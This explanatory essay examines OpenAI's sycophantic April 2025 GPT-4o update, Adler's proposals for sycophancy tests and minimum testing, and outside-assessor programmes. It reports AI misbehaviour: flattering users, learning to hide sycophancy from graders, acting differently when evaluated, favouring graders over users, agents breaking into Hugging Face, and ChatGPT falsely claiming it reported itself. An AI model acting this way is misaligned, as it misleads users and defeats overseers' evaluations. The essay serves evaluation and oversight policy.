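Even with a test for every rule, some rules may be tested poorly. For example, a few factual questions on sycophancy would have completed the checklist without covering the kind of reply users complained about. OpenAI released its first full set of Model Spec evaluations in March 2026, almost eleven months after Adler asked for one.

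### Hiding sycophancy from the test

Adler warned Goldman that a company might only teach its model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". This can happen if graders recognise lavish praise but miss subtler flattery, because a candid answer and a subtly flattering one can then earn the same reward. As a result, training discourages lavish praise without encouraging candour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flatters users in 60% of conversations and that graders would easily spot flattery in one conversation out of five. Training cuts the rate to 5% in those conversations and changes nothing in the rest. A test built from only those easy conversations would show a fall from 60% to 5%, but the rate across all conversations would fall only to 49%.

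Adding a test helps least when engineers also train the model to pass it. A company can reduce this problem by keeping some test questions out of training and by using varied formats, such as multiple choice, long conversations, and the same conflict told from each side. Even then, if engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes, they may choose the version that is best at passing the tests.

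Adler gave Goldman no experiment to support the argument, but later research makes it more plausible. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, summarises the organisation's joint work with OpenAI. That work found that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated, and that they can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning continues. Both findings involve a model responding to whoever scores it, though neither is about flattery.

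The blogger Goedecke writes that sycophancy can also involve disagreement, and expects newer models to show more sophisticated kinds. For example, someone who is proud of welcoming criticism might enjoy a mild objection that leaves their plan intact. A test that counts agreement would not classify that reply as sycophantic. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would probably require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

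The test is still worth running despite these limitations, and Adler still wanted one. Even a test that catches only obvious sycophancy might well have caught the April update, which was very obviously sycophantic.

### Time to test, and a floor for every company

Adler proposed a minimum testing period while OpenAI was speeding up its releases. In April 2025, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed a Financial Times report that GPT-4 had six months of safety testing, while testers had only days to test a new model, o3. Sources attributed the shorter testing time to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

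Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that a company that tests carefully falls behind rivals that rush, or at least fears that it will. If every company had to spend a minimum time on testing, a careful one could take that time without falling behind. He called the proposal "far from a panacea" and suggested that a minimum could also cover the number of testers, the computing power they get, and which threats they test for and how.

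Those additions matter because extra time alone might not have prevented the April launch. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation to run in the extra weeks, although the testers who thought the model felt off could have used that time to find out why. A rule written for new models also might not have applied to an update of GPT-4o. If it had, a compulsory month of testing would have caused considerable delays. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks, so the testing would have taken up two-fifths of each interval.

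His second proposal was to "lift up the floor" by setting minimum practices for all companies. He was responding to Anthropic's idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading company makes safety a selling point and its rivals have to match it. Adler accepts that this works to a degree, because a company will hurry to fix an untrustworthy model when customers complain, as OpenAI did in April. But he points out that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

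He had already raised concerns about competition when he announced his departure from OpenAI, calling the race towards artificial general intelligence a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). On the podcast he argued that a company that thinks it is losing will become more desperate and take bigger risks, and that nothing forces it to drop out. He also said that when another developer allowed some use of its models without a guardrail, that was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would allow it too.

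Sycophancy strengthens his case because it can help a company compete. Users preferred the April version, so a company that released a blunter chatbot might have lost customers, at least for a while, to a competitor whose chatbot flattered them.

The main objection is cost. After its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened security around training and evaluation, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Fortune (2026). Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that if such requirements spread, they would burden smaller developers most. This is a serious objection to long compulsory waits or heavy security rules, but a weak one to a sycophancy evaluation as cheap as Adler's.

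Adler responds to the concern about competition by arguing that a common rule delays every company equally. The delay is equal only where the rule applies. He expected that if the European Union's code of practice for AI had real force, many companies would lobby against it, refuse to sign, or keep some products out of Europe. A common delay also doesn't help users who are waiting for a real improvement.

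Adler discussed liability as an alternative to a fixed testing period. Under SB 1047, a failed California bill that OpenAI opposed, companies training very expensive models would have had to put a safety plan on record. A company could have been held liable if its model caused a catastrophe and the company had behaved unreasonably. Each company could have decided how long to test, but the bill was aimed at catastrophes and would have done little about a flattering chatbot.

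### OpenAI's commitments of May 2025

OpenAI's own fixes were more specific to the April failure. The table lists four of its commitments of 2 May.

| Commitment | Weakness it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process | OpenAI had none | Which kinds of sycophancy they cover, and what score is good enough |
| Treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when other numbers look good | Good A/B results outweighed the testers' doubts | How strong a doubt must be before it stops a launch |
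| Add an opt-in "alpha" test with users in some cases | Few people outside the company gave detailed feedback before launch | Whether volunteers resemble ordinary users |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | The release note told users very little | Limitations that OpenAI has not noticed |

The second commitment is the most important because it covers the launch decision as well as the measurement. OpenAI promised to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", so managers could no longer dismiss testers' unease merely because nobody had measured it. But OpenAI itself still weighs that unease against the benefits of launching.

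In its earlier post, OpenAI had also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and to offer users more ways to personalise ChatGPT. The first promise addresses the suspected cause, since people may like a flattering answer today and later regret acting on it. It is also hard to carry out, because users can give a thumbs-up immediately but may not regret the answer for months. Personalisation could reduce or increase sycophancy, since some users would ask for bluntness and others for praise. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs-up data.

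The March 2026 Model Spec evaluations are the clearest sign that OpenAI followed through, since it had also promised to test more of the Spec. GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores are also consistent with better testing, though they don't show which change produced the improvement. The promise to block launches is harder for outsiders to check, because the public may never hear about a version OpenAI held back because testers disliked its manner. ChatGPT-5.3, which was released, still sided with users too readily.

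OpenAI also conceded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it find subtle problems. Critics of Adler's checklist could make the same point, since nobody can write a test for a fault they haven't imagined. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that companies should publish in advance how robust they believe their safeguards are, which would partly address this problem. If a model then misbehaved, outsiders could tell whether the company had accepted a known risk or missed something. If OpenAI had told users in April that some testers found the new version slightly off, the sycophancy would have seemed less surprising.

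Users' conversations can then supply new tests. After studying Allan Brooks's conversation, in which ChatGPT falsely claimed to have reported itself to OpenAI, Adler recommended that companies stop misleading users about what their AI can do, Futurism reported. OpenAI could easily test for this. It knows whether ChatGPT can send such a report, so a tester only has to ask for one and check whether ChatGPT's answer is true.

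### Outside assessors

In early 2026 Adler published a post titled "Don't let OpenAI grade its own homework", according to Reletter's *Clear-Eyed AI* listing. He had made a related argument on the podcast a year earlier, about the risk of AI systems that improve themselves. He said governments need some form of audit to verify that companies have analysed such a risk, rather than taking it on faith.

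A dispute that February showed the difficulty of letting OpenAI judge itself. Nolan (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused the company of breaking California's new AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The dispute did not concern sycophancy. A violation could have led to millions of dollars in fines, whereas OpenAI's May 2025 commitments were voluntary.

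Outside testing was also largely voluntary. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one interviewee said that because companies choose whether to give access, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing windows and limited access to the same problem.

OpenAI went further on 16 November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four organisations, whose staff will get access to some of its internal resources. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the safeguards around them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

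None of the four announced assignments mentions sycophancy. The initial work focuses on models during training and internal use, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will set its own priorities within the run it is studying, so it could pursue sycophancy if it found any there.

The emphasis on training makes sense for other dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. But the April update's fault was plain in the finished model, and an outside tester with a few days and the right questions could probably have found it.

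Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to the failure of April 2025. For six weeks from early December, its staff will judge the scope and quality of selected OpenAI evaluations, including tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. A reviewer with that task in April 2025 might have noticed that a sycophancy test was missing. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, however, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

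Critics think the access is too narrow. Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

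The Slack restriction would have mattered in April 2025 if employees are right that a Slack channel was devoted to the model's sycophancy. An assessor under the 2026 terms could not have read that channel. They would have had to learn of the concern from an approved employee or from the model's answers. Apollo Research also needs a formal statement from OpenAI, or independent evidence, before it can publish what employees tell it.

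Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce can request more access as it works. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so if it asks to see the sycophancy evaluations, the public should learn whether OpenAI agreed.
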